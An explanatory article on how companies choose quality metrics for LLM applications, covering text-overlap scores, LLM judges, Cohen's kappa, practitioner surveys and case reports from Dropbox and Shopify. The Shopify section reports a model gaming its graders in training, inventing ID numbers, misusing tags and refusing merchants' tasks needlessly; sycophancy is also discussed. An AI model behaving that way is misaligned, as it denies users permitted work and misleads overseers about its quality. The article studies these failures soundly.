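# How organizations deploying LLM applications choose quality metrics, and what those metrics miss

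## LLM applications and the metrics available to their makers

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of writing to produce text one fragment at a time. An LLM application is a product that a company builds around such a model, such as a support assistant on a shop's website or a tool that drafts clinical notes from a recorded consultation. Besides the model, the application includes prompts (the developer's written instructions, which accompany every request), documents the software looks up, tools it can call (such as a refund system), and the user interface.

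Most companies that make LLM applications do not train the model themselves. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You’re Skimping On* describes the usual process. The team picks a vendor's model and begins by adjusting the prompt. If the task needs company data, the team adds retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds relevant passages in the company's files and puts them into the prompt. If the results are still not good enough, the team may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. Each of these steps can improve some answers and make others worse, so the team needs a way to tell whether the product improved after each one.

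### Why a benchmark score does not settle the matter

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 19 people who develop LLM products, distinguishes this model-level evaluation from product-level evaluation, which also covers the interface and how people work with the system.

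A team can change an LLM application a great deal without changing the model. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested two small open models on 30 cases per task under five versions of the prompt. On questions to be answered from supplied documents, one of the models, Qwen 2.5, passed 26 cases with the original prompt and 9 after Commey appended general-purpose rules to the user's message. Qwen 2.5's benchmark scores would have stayed the same, because the model had not changed. The sample was small, though, and the test checked only for citation marks and expected terms.

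Benchmark tasks may also differ from the job at hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two at the top of the group's own benchmark index, met its standard for employees. Developers may also see a composite benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why, as Mullen and Gunderman (2026) describe in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They recommend supplementing the benchmark with small checks on single behaviors, such as whether an agent (an LLM application that acts through tools over several steps) searches the web when a user asks about today's weather.

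### Four decisions

A statement such as "We measure quality by user satisfaction" combines four decisions, which van der Maden and colleagues call the construct, the measurement, the metric and the criterion. The construct is the quality the team wants, for instance that a shop's customer leaves with a true and usable answer. The measurement is how the team observes it. Reviewers might compare answers with the shop's policy documents, or customers might rate them. The metric is the number computed from those observations, such as the share of answers without a false statement. The criterion is the threshold for release, perhaps that this share must reach 98%. In their example, accuracy is the construct and "F1 > 0.95" is the criterion, where F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a system's hits that are genuine with the share of genuine cases it finds.

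A team can get any one of these wrong while the others are sound. When choosing what to observe, for example, it might measure "helpfulness" by a task completion rate, a satisfaction score or an expert's quality rating, each of which covers a different part of what the word means. All three are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for a quality that is harder to observe.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines two ways to summarize repeated attempts at one task: the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and the chance that all *k* do. For an agent that succeeds three times in four, the figures for three attempts are about 98% and 42%. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may reasonably look at the higher figure, but a business whose customers each get one attempt should worry about the lower.

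Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65% of the items on a grading list in an earlier round of the Epoch tests. They count this as failure because a supervisor would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. A company with a 60% release threshold would have counted the same score as a pass.

### The families of metric

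The oldest automatic metrics compare an output with an approved reference text. Exact match gives 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. Text-overlap scores give partial credit. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which is common for summaries, both range from 0 to 1 and rise with the amount of shared wording, according to Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics*. Word overlap can rate a wrong answer above a correct one, as Commey's example shows. If the reference is "The capital of France is Paris," the correct answer "Paris serves as France's capital" shares only two whole words with it and gets an F1 of 0.36, while "The capital of France is Lyon" shares five of six and gets 0.83. BERTScore, a later metric, compares numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves, but it also needs a reference.

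A fluency score grades how well a text reads. Google Cloud's sample rubric awards 1, 0 or −1 based on whether sentences flow smoothly and connect logically. The score doesn't measure accuracy, so "Your refund will arrive within three working days" would earn full marks even if the shop's refunds take three weeks.

Fluency grades now often come from an LLM judge, a language model that a team instructs to grade or compare an application's outputs. The judge can score one answer (pointwise) or pick the better of two (pairwise). For example, it might receive a customer's question, the assistant's answer and the returns policy, and reply "pass" if the policy supports the answer. A reference answer helps but is optional, which is much of the reason teams use judges for open-ended text. Judges make mistakes, as other LLM applications do. Anthropic advises letting the judge reply "Unknown" and using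 a separate judge for each quality being graded.

The remaining families draw on users or on real-world outcomes. A thumbs rating is a user's optional verdict on an answer, as when the customer reads the delivery date and clicks thumbs-up. Implicit signals are behavior that the team interprets as a verdict. For example, when a customer rephrases the same question, it suggests that the first answer failed. *Strategic Decision Framework for Enterprise LLM Adoption* (2025) lists time spent in chats among such measures. These measures need a lot of interpretation, since a long chat may mean that the user is absorbed or stuck. Support departments also have their own signal, the containment rate, defined as the share of conversations that end without a human agent.

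An A/B test randomly assigns each user one of two versions and compares the results. A shop might use a new prompt for half its customers and compare how many in each group return the next day. The test is an experimental design rather than a metric. Random assignment lets the team attribute a difference to the change, but what the difference means depends on which outcome the team chose to count.

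Task success is whether the user's job got done, as judged by a test, a record or a later outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked," but the task succeeds only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, a refund task succeeds if the payment system lists the refund as processed. Such checks come closest to measuring what the user wanted, but they can still give wrong results. When Anthropic ran its model Claude Opus 4.5 on the CORE-Bench benchmark, the model first scored 42%, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". It scored 95% after researchers fixed the faults and gave it a less restrictive setup.

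### When each is available, and the cost

Before launch, a team has no users to observe, so it can only evaluate offline, by scoring the system on a stored set of cases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a widely used chat product, gives a typical example. Paid annotators compared the new version's replies with another model's. The developers also used public benchmarks, custom checks based on LLM judges or fixed rules, and scores from reward models, which are trained to predict which replies people will prefer. Online evaluation, which scores the system on live traffic, becomes possible only after release. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, describes offline tests as cheaper and simpler but too coarse for the full range of responses an agent may have to give.

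The dollar figures below are Commey's approximations from earlier literature; most of the entries on live methods follow Anthropic's comparison.

| Metric | What it requires | When available | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, BERTScore | A reference for each case | Before launch | $0.01 to $0.10 per 1,000 answers; seconds to minutes |
| LLM judge | Written criteria | Before launch and on live traffic | $10 to $50 per 1,000; hours |
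| Human review | Trained raters or experts | Before launch and on samples of live traffic | $1,000 or more per 1,000; days |
| Thumbs ratings | A button and willing users | After launch | Little to collect, but few users respond |
| Implicit signals | Logs of user behavior | After launch | Work on logging; noisy |
| A/B test | Two working versions and enough traffic | After launch | Days or weeks |
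| Task success | A test, record or later outcome | Before launch in a simulated setting; afterwards in live records | Low where software can check; otherwise the wait for the outcome |

These ranges are only a rough guide, because the price depends on who the grader is and what they have to read. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, an LLM judge cost $629 for 2,304 reports. That is about 27 cents per report, or $273 per thousand, several times the top of Commey's range. Expert graders cost even more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) collected 3,069 judgments of legal work from 51 lawyers and valued their time at $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment.

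Human annotation is more expensive than an LLM judge but not always more accurate. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared an LLM judge with human annotators on 522 summaries of support cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the standard. The judge worked about 15 times faster and agreed more closely with the auditor on almost every measure. However, the rubric had only three yes-or-no questions, which is close to the most favorable setting for an LLM judge.

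Teams can easily overlook how many test cases they need to compare two versions of a product. Commey suggests 400 to 600 per version to detect a difference of five percentage points in pass rate, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of noticing a real difference. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 430 per version if the pass rates are 90% and 95%, but about 1,250 if they are 70% and 75%. A team with a mediocre product therefore needs a larger test set to detect the same difference than a team with a nearly finished one, yet Commey's guideline for a first suite is 100 examples.

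### Checking a judge with Cohen's kappa

Before relying on an LLM judge, a team would normally have people label a sample of answers and see how often the judge agrees with them. Percent agreement is the obvious summary, and it misleads when nearly all the answers are of one kind. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

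Here p_o is the observed proportion of agreement, and p_e is the proportion expected if each rater assigned labels at random but at their own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. They agree on 17, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

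If an application's answers are correct 95% of the time, a judge that passes every answer agrees with the human labels on 95% of cases, yet it catches no wrong answers. The agreement expected by chance, p_e, is also 1.00 × 0.95 + 0 × 0.05 = 0.95, so the numerator of kappa is zero, and so is kappa.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three LLM evaluators labeled the same answers under identical prompts. In one category, all three marked nearly everything "false", so their percent agreement was high, but their kappa was low because they disagreed about which answers were the exceptions. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all comparisons, below the 0.60 customarily required for strong agreement.

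*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticizes kappa because it can fall toward zero when one class is rare, even if the judge handles that class well. Suppose a judge passes 95% of correct answers and catches 80% of wrong ones. Kappa is 0.75 on a test set where half the answers are wrong, 0.55 where 5% are wrong, and 0.22 where 1% are wrong. *Balanced Accuracy* proposes using the average of the two rates instead, which is 87.5% for this judge in all three cases and 50% for a judge that passes everything. But the fall in kappa also reflects a real problem. When only 5% of answers are wrong, more than half of the answers this judge rejects are correct, which matters to a team that plans to act on each rejection. It seems best to report the two rates separately alongside any single figure.

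### A support assistant in two versions

Suppose a company tests two versions of a support assistant on the same 1,000 customer questions. Version A hands a question to staff when it lacks a reliable answer, while Version B answers every question.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 760 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 240 |
| Handed to staff | 200 | 0 |
| Accuracy (right answers out of 1,000) | 70% | 76% |
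| Containment rate | 80% | 100% |

B scores six points higher on accuracy and twenty points higher on containment rate, but it also gives 140 more wrong answers. B can be thought of as version A with the handover switched off. On the 200 questions that A passed to staff, B gets 60 right and 140 wrong. Accuracy counts those 140 wrong answers the same as handovers, because neither is a right answer, and the containment rate counts all 200 as successes.

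If the team counts only the questions each version answered, the order reverses, with A right 87.5% of the time and B 76%. A is not necessarily the better product, because handing questions over to staff costs money and makes customers wait. This measure ignores both, so an assistant that handed over 999 questions and answered one correctly would score 100%. Which version to release depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a handover counts as zero, A comes out ahead once a wrong answer does more than about 0.43 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

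Handing a question to a person is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or stating that the answer is unknown. To abstain on the right questions, an application needs some calibration, meaning agreement between how confident it appears and how often it is right. Commey describes how good calibration allows low-confidence answers to go to a person for review while the rest go straight to the customer.

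### Confident error and sycophancy

A confident error is a wrong answer that an application states without any sign of doubt. If version B always sounds sure, all 240 of its wrong answers are confident errors. A customer who senses doubt may ask for a human agent, which lowers the containment rate, but one who believes a false answer has no reason to ask, so the error doesn't lower the rate.

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. People tend to mention the two together, and they overlap, but either can occur alone.

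An assistant can be confidently wrong without being sycophantic, as in this example adapted from Commey. A customer asks whether the Business plan includes single sign-on (SSO), which lets staff use one login for many services. The plan does not include it, and the document the assistant retrieved lists only shared workspaces and priority support. The assistant replies, "Yes, SSO is included." The customer had not indicated which answer they hoped for, so the error was not sycophantic.

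An assistant can be sycophantic without making a confident error. For example, a customer might insist that the warranty covers water damage when it does not. The assistant has the warranty text, but replies that it cannot be certain and that the customer makes a good point and may well be right. Although this reply expresses doubt, it is sycophantic because it favors the customer's view over a text that would have settled the question.

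Factual errors and sycophancy call for different checks. A reviewer with the plan's feature list can catch the sign-on mistake by reading that one reply. Sycophancy often shows only when a tester asks about water damage twice, once neutrally and once with the customer's opinion attached, and the answer changes. If the assistant had told the insistent customer "Yes, you're covered," the reply would have been both wrong and sycophantic, and the customer would have had good reason to click thumbs-up until the claim was refused.

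## Surveys and interviews: what product teams measure and why

Most public knowledge of how companies evaluate LLM applications comes from asking the people who build them. Van der Maden and colleagues held their 19 interviews between February and May 2025. The participants included engineers, designers, researchers and marketing staff at companies ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied one company, Microsoft, through 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers agents at many companies. It draws on 20 cases examined through interviews and a survey of 306 people, 86 of whom described a system in production or in a pilot.

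Two larger surveys come from firms with a financial interest in the field. LangChain, which sells evaluation software, collected 1,340 responses for its *State of Agent Engineering* over two weeks in November and December 2025. The newest figures come from a conference talk, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering*, in which Yaron (2026) presented answers from 1,048 people. Yaron is a partner at Amplify, which invests in companies serving AI engineers, and ran the survey with the software companies Notion and Vercel.

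### Methods in use

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people. Seventeen collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts, and 13 ran some kind of automated test. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which someone types requests into the product and judges the answers by feel. Only three used LLM judges. One checked whether the retrieved documents supported a chatbot's answers, and another scored outputs for truthfulness and completeness. A fourth had considered a judge but rejected it as an untraceable "black box".

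These categories are broad. Expert review included lawyers checking legal accuracy and interior designers scoring a retailer's product. User feedback ranged from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to sessions in which a researcher watched people think aloud. Six participants doubted that simple ratings were very useful. One, who worked on legal research, explained that an answer can go wrong in several specific ways and a thumbs-down doesn't show which. Another team added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction.

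A participant who worked on a voice interface for cars described observing sessions in which the assistant did something only roughly related to the user's request. The engineers called this a bug, but the users were delighted and thought the assistant had done what they asked. These sessions would have counted as successes by thumbs rating but as failures when checked against the specification.

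In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of respondents (23 people) relied on human checking and 52% (16 people) on LLM judges or related methods. Only 31 people answered this question, which was in an optional second part of the questionnaire. Even if they were a random sample of everyone with a deployed agent, the true share relying on LLM judges or related methods could be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

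In the case studies, 15 of the 20 teams (75%) had no benchmark set and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of live traffic, partly because of the work needed to build one. Regulated industries have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labeling their own. Another team adapted its agent to each client's tools and local way of speaking, so no single test set would have covered all its deployments.

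Every case-study team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample is important because a wrong answer that sounds certain may well get a high score, and experts would then see it only if it was in the sample.

In LangChain's survey, 52.4% of respondents ran offline evaluations, 37.3% ran online ones, and 29.5% ran neither. Respondents with agents in production were more likely to run online evaluations (44.8%) and less likely to run none (22.8%). Far more organizations (89%) had some form of observability, meaning records of what the agent did at each step. Many teams therefore store the evidence needed for an evaluation but don't score it. Few respondents used text-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE.

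In Yaron's survey, manual review and vibe checks were most common (61%), followed by human preference feedback (45%), LLM judges (41%) and stored test sets (27%). Eleven percent reported no formal process. When asked separately what they monitored in production, respondents most often named quality or task success (56%), followed by cost (48%), then incorrect outputs and user satisfaction (37% each).

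### Why the adoption figures differ

A reader who wants to know how many teams use LLM judges can find answers ranging from 16% to 53%.

| Study | Period | People counted | Reported use of LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues | Published 2024 | Microsoft staff | 50.6% had tried them |
| Van der Maden and colleagues | February to May 2025 | 19 interviewees | 3 people (16%) |
| Pan and colleagues | July to October 2025 | 31 builders of deployed agents | 52%, including related methods |
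| LangChain | November to December 2025 | Apparently only organizations that evaluate | 53.3% |
| Yaron | 2026 | Respondents at mostly small organizations | 41% |

Some of the gap comes from wording. Nahar and colleagues count anyone who has tried a practice as having adopted it, including people who did not find it useful. Pan and colleagues label their 52% "LLM-as-a-judge", but their questionnaire lists six techniques under that heading. One of them, having a model answer the same question several times and comparing the results, involves no judge.

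The denominators differ too. LangChain introduces its 53.3% as a figure for organizations that run evaluations. If that is the base, and 29.5% of respondents run none, then about 38% of all the organizations in the survey use judges, which is close to Yaron's 41%. The same correction lowers LangChain's figure for human review from 59.8% to 42%, well below Yaron's 61%. But Yaron's answer option also mentioned vibe checks, so a developer who tries a few prompts before each release could tick that box and still tell LangChain that the team doesn't evaluate. This may also partly explain why 29.5% of LangChain's sample reported no evaluation, while only 11% of Yaron's reported no formal process.

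The samples have little in common. Microsoft has an in-house framework for LLM judges, whereas van der Maden and colleagues sought participants without dedicated evaluation infrastructure. About 68% of Yaron's respondents worked at organizations with fewer than 100 people, compared with 49% of LangChain's. Of LangChain's respondents, 63% came from the technology industry. Pan and colleagues found many respondents through agent-building events and their own professional networks, and they caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

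The table therefore cannot show a trend. The earliest figure is about as high as the two from late 2025, and the lowest falls between those dates. Across the studies, though, human judgment remains the most common form of evaluation.

Survey figures can also change when other papers cite them. Nahar and colleagues report that 76.6% of respondents mentioned spending manual effort on testing. Van der Maden and colleagues cite this as teams spending 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, which is a much stronger claim.

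### How teams choose a metric

At Microsoft, 46.5% of survey respondents said their teams tend to choose metrics ad hoc, and 31.2% said teams rely on common metrics without considering whether these fit the use case. One engineer said, "We just pick the ones that we are interested in." Fifty-seven percent had tried to define their own metrics with help from experts such as linguists, and usually needed several rounds to get them right.

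Van der Maden and colleagues asked people how they chose metrics and heard largely practical reasons. One data scientist chose measurements "that I can actively do something to improve" and that were easy to interpret. A number that nobody can influence is of little use to a developer, but choosing metrics this way favors the parts of a product that developers control directly. A team can raise a retrieval score by adjusting the search settings, but it may have no comparable way to reduce the number of customers who leave with a false belief.

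Another team, working on content moderation, reported an F1 score because it wanted one number that people could grasp even without knowing what F1 is. The team's data scientist knew they could have reported precision and recall, the two rates F1 combines, separately, but thought this would not help. Suppose one moderation system is right about 95% of the posts it flags and finds 60% of the harmful ones, while another is right about 60% and finds 95%. Both have an F1 of 0.74. The first leaves two in five harmful posts online, while two in five of the posts the second flags are harmless. Most companies would strongly prefer one system over the other, but they couldn't tell the two apart from F1 alone.

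Teams may also choose a metric because colleagues can agree on it. One participant called a meeting about what the team meant by quality and found that designers, product managers and engineers were "all talking about completely different things". They settled on groundedness, meaning whether the supplied documents support the answer, because it drew the fewest objections. Groundedness is reasonable to measure, but an answer can be fully grounded in an outdated policy document and still mislead a customer.

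Microsoft teams told Nahar and colleagues that they still used metrics from earlier software, including monthly active users, thumbs ratings and a sequence called "seen, tried, kept", which records whether customers noticed a feature, tried it and accepted its output. They also used a happiness index that counts a session as successful if the user completes it without a failure. If "failure" means a technical fault, a session with a fluent but wrong answer can still count as a success. One engineer doubted that the team had any signal that its generated content was good.

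Privacy rules narrow the choice further, because Microsoft's developers generally cannot read commercial customers' conversations and have to use signals that do not require it. In the survey, 24.8% of respondents had tried letting an LLM read the conversations and return only an assessment. One team also showed users the LLM's rating of an output and asked whether they agreed, which gave the team some check on the ratings without revealing any customer's text.

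Several Microsoft teams also count how often the application apologizes, treating an apology as a sign of low confidence. This metric could reward confident errors. In the earlier support assistant example, version A handed difficult questions to staff, while version B answered them and was mostly wrong. If version A apologizes whenever it hands over a question, switching to version B would sharply cut the apology rate, which would appear on the team's dashboard as an improvement.

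Companies that build agents often measure time. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 80% of respondents with deployed agents wanted higher productivity, while 12% named reducing risk. The interviewed teams commonly compared how long a task took with the agent and with an alternative. They could make this comparison almost immediately, but harm tends to show up later. For example, a team whose agents handle insurance authorization learns about mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. Until then, a quick wrong decision counts as time saved. Software is one of the few exceptions, because developers can compile and test an agent's code within minutes.

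Even measuring time saved requires a comparison. Only 39% of respondents had formally compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work, so it is unclear how the rest would know how much time they saved.

### The results-actionability gap

Van der Maden and colleagues use the term "results-actionability gap" for when a team has evaluation results but cannot turn them into improvements. Seventeen of their 19 participants described some version of it.

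User feedback sometimes identifies a real problem without showing how to fix it. One team tested a training chatbot with a range of people, and a young Black woman said it sounded patronizing. The developers had not noticed this and took it seriously, but they could not tell from her comment whether to change the instructions about tone, the chatbot's persona, the length of its replies or the order of the conversation.

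In other cases, teams have a precise score but can't tell what caused it. A designer asked what a team should do with an unexplained score of 4.6 out of 10. The fault might lie in the prompt, the model, the search settings or the way the software divides documents into passages. Another participant said the trouble can come from a combination of six components, so the team has to write a whole new set of tests to find the cause.

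A third difficulty is that some teams never decide what a bad score would mean. One participant asked colleagues what they would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product if scores were poor. The best answer was that they would "monitor for trends". In the earlier section's terms, this team had a construct, a measurement and a metric but no criterion, so no score would have required it to act.

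As a result, some teams discard the whole design and start again because that seems easier than finding the fault. Others release the product with known problems. One data scientist described raising faults late in development and being told that the product was going live and the team would deal with them later. The team then had a list of known issues that nobody would ever invest in fixing.

Van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning for this before the first test. For each component, a team would write down the most likely failure, how it would notice the failure and what it could adjust in response. It would then change one thing at a time and record the effect. This advice is based on what participants said had worked for them, and nobody has compared teams that follow it with teams that do not. Changing one thing at a time also has a known weakness when components interact, because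 it leaves most combinations untested. With six components that have two settings each, a team that changes each component once from its current setup will see only seven of the 64 possible combinations.

Amplify Partners' *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), the written account of Yaron's survey, found that most respondents adapt their application's behavior by updating prompts. Prompt edits are quick and easy, but Commey's experiment showed that a plausible edit can do a lot of damage. A team that edits the prompt in response to a low score still needs a test that can detect whether the edit made things worse.

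### What self-reports leave open

These studies all record what people say they do. Respondents may describe the process they intend to follow, or the one they think a careful team should have. Those who agree to take part may also care more about evaluation than those who don't. Nahar and colleagues emailed 12,878 people at Microsoft. Fewer than 3% responded, and only 182 of the 332 respondents went on to the questions about LLMs.

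A larger problem is that popularity is weak evidence that a metric tracks quality. Nahar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how well the practices work. About 93% of the people who had tried LLM judges found them at least somewhat useful, yet 65.6% of respondents reported that evaluations using LLMs are unreliable and often need several attempts before a team can tell a real problem from a random one. A judge that makes frequent mistakes may still save a reviewer hours of reading. Nahar and colleagues also found teams using judges for tasks where an exact check would have worked better, such as checking whether generated code has valid syntax.

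Testing whether a metric works requires comparing its scores with what happened to users, and none of the five studies does this. They do not report how many wrong answers a judge accepted, or how often customers gave a thumbs-up to a false answer. Pan and colleagues say they are now pursuing direct audits of deployed systems, which could begin to provide such comparisons.

The surveys reveal even less about sycophancy. Yaron's monitoring question offered options for incorrect outputs, safety violations, slow responses and several other problems, but none for telling users what they want to hear. A team that tracked sycophancy would have had to choose "quality" or "other", so the survey cannot show whether teams ignore the problem. It provides somewhat more information about confident errors, because "hallucinations or incorrect outputs" was an option, and 37% chose it. In the same survey,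 61% said that hallucinations were where agents most often failed or frustrated them. The two questions may concern different systems, since developers use agents as well as build them, but the difference suggests that some teams worry about false answers without monitoring them.

### The dispute over vibe checks

Researchers disagree about whether vibe checks are a stage that teams should outgrow. Van der Maden and colleagues think the checks are necessary because LLM applications produce different answers from one run to the next, reasonable people disagree about which answers are good, and familiar scores do not show how to fix a problem. A person who reads the outputs can notice qualities that nobody has yet defined. One participant called the checks "irreplaceable".

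Some of these checks are methodical. The designer of a creative writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, read the lines aloud, asked whether they sounded like a real person, and scored them out of ten in a very large spreadsheet. A data scientist who built tools for law enforcement prompted the model informally to work out what to look for, then generated many more samples under different settings for users to rate.

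The opposing view is that teams rely on feel because they lack something better. Zhou and colleagues studied text-generation systems before the current generation of LLMs and described practitioners as being in an "in-between phase" in which they used whatever metrics they could find. Nahar and colleagues call manual testing labor-intensive and inefficient, and report that some teams skipped automation to move quickly and later regretted it. Many people who rely on vibe checks are also uneasy about them. One described the team's evaluation as "not at all scientific", and 11 of the 19 interviewees were trying to turn informal methods into something reusable.

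Vibe checks may remain popular because they are indispensable, or because most teams have not yet found time to replace them. Yaron's 61% is consistent with either explanation, and no study here compares the products of teams that kept their vibe checks with those of teams that replaced them.

Judging output by feel probably works better when the quality being judged is visible in the text. A reader can tell whether dialogue sounds natural, which is most of what matters for a writing assistant. But a reader can't tell from an answer alone whether a refund takes three days or three weeks, and may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The developer of a system that transcribes clinical conversations warned that one wrong word can negate the rest of a report. A reviewer probably won't catch that word just by checking whether the note reads well, but may catch it by comparing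 the note with the recording.

Small samples are another limitation. If a fault appears in 2% of conversations, a developer who tries 20 prompts has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it. Developers can also miss problems with tone, as the team with the patronizing chatbot discovered.

Still, informal checks can find faults that no one has written a test for. Some of OpenAI's testers found one in a GPT-4o update, but the company overruled them and released the update in April 2025. One way to keep that benefit is to turn impressions into written criteria. A participant who builds an educational platform lists what he likes and dislikes in its stories and gives the list to an LLM. He found it more useful to have the model point to specific weak passages than to have it give numerical scores, and he makes the final decision himself.

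## Company reports: how single products were evaluated

Some companies publish engineering reports on a single product that are detailed enough to explain why its team replaced one metric with another. In many of these reports, an early metric looks good while users receive bad answers. Someone reads the answers, and the team then builds an LLM judge and revises its instructions until its verdicts agree with human labels. Evidently AI's *How companies evaluate LLM systems* (2025), a round-up by a company that sells evaluation tools, describes judges checked against human reviewers at GitHub, Webflow and DoorDash. Companies differ a good deal in how much they reveal about how closely judges and humans agreed and what happened after release.

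### Dropbox Dash

Dropbox's Dash is an assistant that searches a company's files and answers questions about them. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes how Dropbox first tested Dash informally and used BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and similar text scores for quick checks. The scores caught answers that were far off course. But some answers that cited no source got high ROUGE scores, and some that named nonexistent files got high BERTScore results. Others were fluent and neatly formatted but had a factual error in the middle of a paragraph.

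One wrong name barely lowers the score, as in Commey's example of Paris and Lyon. If Dash says the travel budget is in "Travel_2025_v2" instead of "Travel_2025_final", the wording and even the meaning are almost the same as in the correct answer, but the employee won't find a file with that name.

Dropbox adopted an LLM judge that scores answers and briefly explains the scores. It checks, for example, whether the source documents support every factual claim. In a sample result, an answer got 4 for factual accuracy, 5 for clarity, 4 for formatting and 1 for citations. The citation score was low because the answer referred to a source that was not among the documents. An average of 3.5 would hide this problem, so it helps that the judge reports the scores separately.

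The team also decided which scores could stop a release. A missing citation blocks a change, as does failing to meet a numerical threshold, such as 0.85 for source F1, which measures whether Dash retrieved the right documents. Scores for tone, formatting and narrative quality appear on dashboards but can't block a change. Every proposed change triggers a test of about 150 questions, including some that the files don't answer. Without those questions, a version of Dash that always gave an answer, even when the files had none, would not lose points for it.

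These gates would still miss some confident errors, since an answer can cite a real, relevant document and misstate its contents. Dropbox checks correctness in larger test runs and on samples of live traffic, but those checks depend on the judge's accuracy. Kulkarni and colleagues say that staff label samples every few weeks to measure how often the judge agrees with people, but they do not publish the results. They also say that engineers review 5–10% of the test suite for each release, and they list task success among the things Dropbox hoped to measure next.

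As Commey's experiment would suggest, many of the regressions came from prompt edits. Changing a single word could ruin citation accuracy.

Like Dropbox, the payments company SumUp found text scores inadequate. According to ZenML's *The Annotated Guide to the Maven Evals Course*, it found ROUGE useless for grading reports on suspected money laundering and built a judge instead. Discord wanted its chatbot to sound casual and tested this without a judge, by checking whether replies began with a lowercase letter.

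### Shopify Sidekick

Shopify's Sidekick helps merchants run their online shops, for instance by listing all their customers in Toronto. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, based on a 2025 conference talk, rejects vibe checks and LLM judges that are only given an instruction like "Rate this 0-10". The Shopify team sampled real merchant conversations and had at least three product experts label them on several criteria. It then measured how well the experts agreed with each other and treated that level of agreement as the most it could expect from an LLM judge.

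The LLM judges' agreement with humans started at a Cohen's kappa of 0.02, barely better than chance. The team raised it to 0.61 by repeatedly revising the judges' prompts, compared with 0.69 between humans. As a final check, the team randomly replaced the judge with a human, and trusted the judge once it was hard to tell the two apart.

The starting figure may be more useful to other companies than the final one. The team knew what it wanted to measure, but its scores were still close to random, and a company that skipped the comparison with people would have had no way to know this. The final figure is harder to interpret because Shopify does not say whether it measured agreement on the same conversations it used to revise the prompts. If it did, 0.61 is probably somewhat too high. Agreement with experts also doesn't rule out mistakes that both the experts and the judge miss.

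Shopify then used the judges to train the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization. In this method, the model attempts the same request several times, and training makes the attempts whose reward is above the group's average more likely. The reward combined the judges' scores with automatic syntax checks.

The model learned to exploit these graders. It sometimes explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting a difficult task. It also invented ID numbers and used customer tags as a catch-all. When a merchant asked for customers with the status "enabled", it searched for customers tagged "enabled", although Shopify has a separate field for account status.

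The tag search is a confident error. It runs normally and returns a result, so a merchant could easily send a promotion to the wrong people. The refusals are the opposite problem, and a team that worried only about confident errors might have welcomed them.

Shopify revised both kinds of grader to recognize these tricks. The accuracy of the syntax checks rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.66 to 0.75. These correlations are not comparable with the kappa of 0.69. In the published results, conversation quality under the more elaborate training method then matched that of a model trained more simply, on example conversations.

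The refusals seem to have persisted. Toloka, which supplies human labels to Shopify and has an interest in presenting the work favorably, later named unnecessary refusals as one of two main causes of low quality in Sidekick's customer lists and business analytics. In one case, Sidekick had just broken down transactions by both location and payment type, but when asked to continue, it refused and told the merchant to choose one. Toloka also describes queries that run without an error but don't do what the merchant intended, such as one with a fixed date that will be wrong next year, a problem no one could see in today's results.

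### A tie offline and a gap in live use

Another part of Sidekick turns a merchant's request into an automated workflow, such as one that tags large orders for review. Shopify trained its own model to replace an agent that prompted a vendor's model. The new model did as well as the old agent on 300 handcrafted test cases. But when Shopify then gave it 1% of live traffic, merchants activated its workflows at a 35% lower rate.

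The test cases covered what Shopify expected merchants to ask. Real merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails and connect outside services, and some only had a question about the product. After the team added training examples for the weak areas, the gap closed within two weeks.

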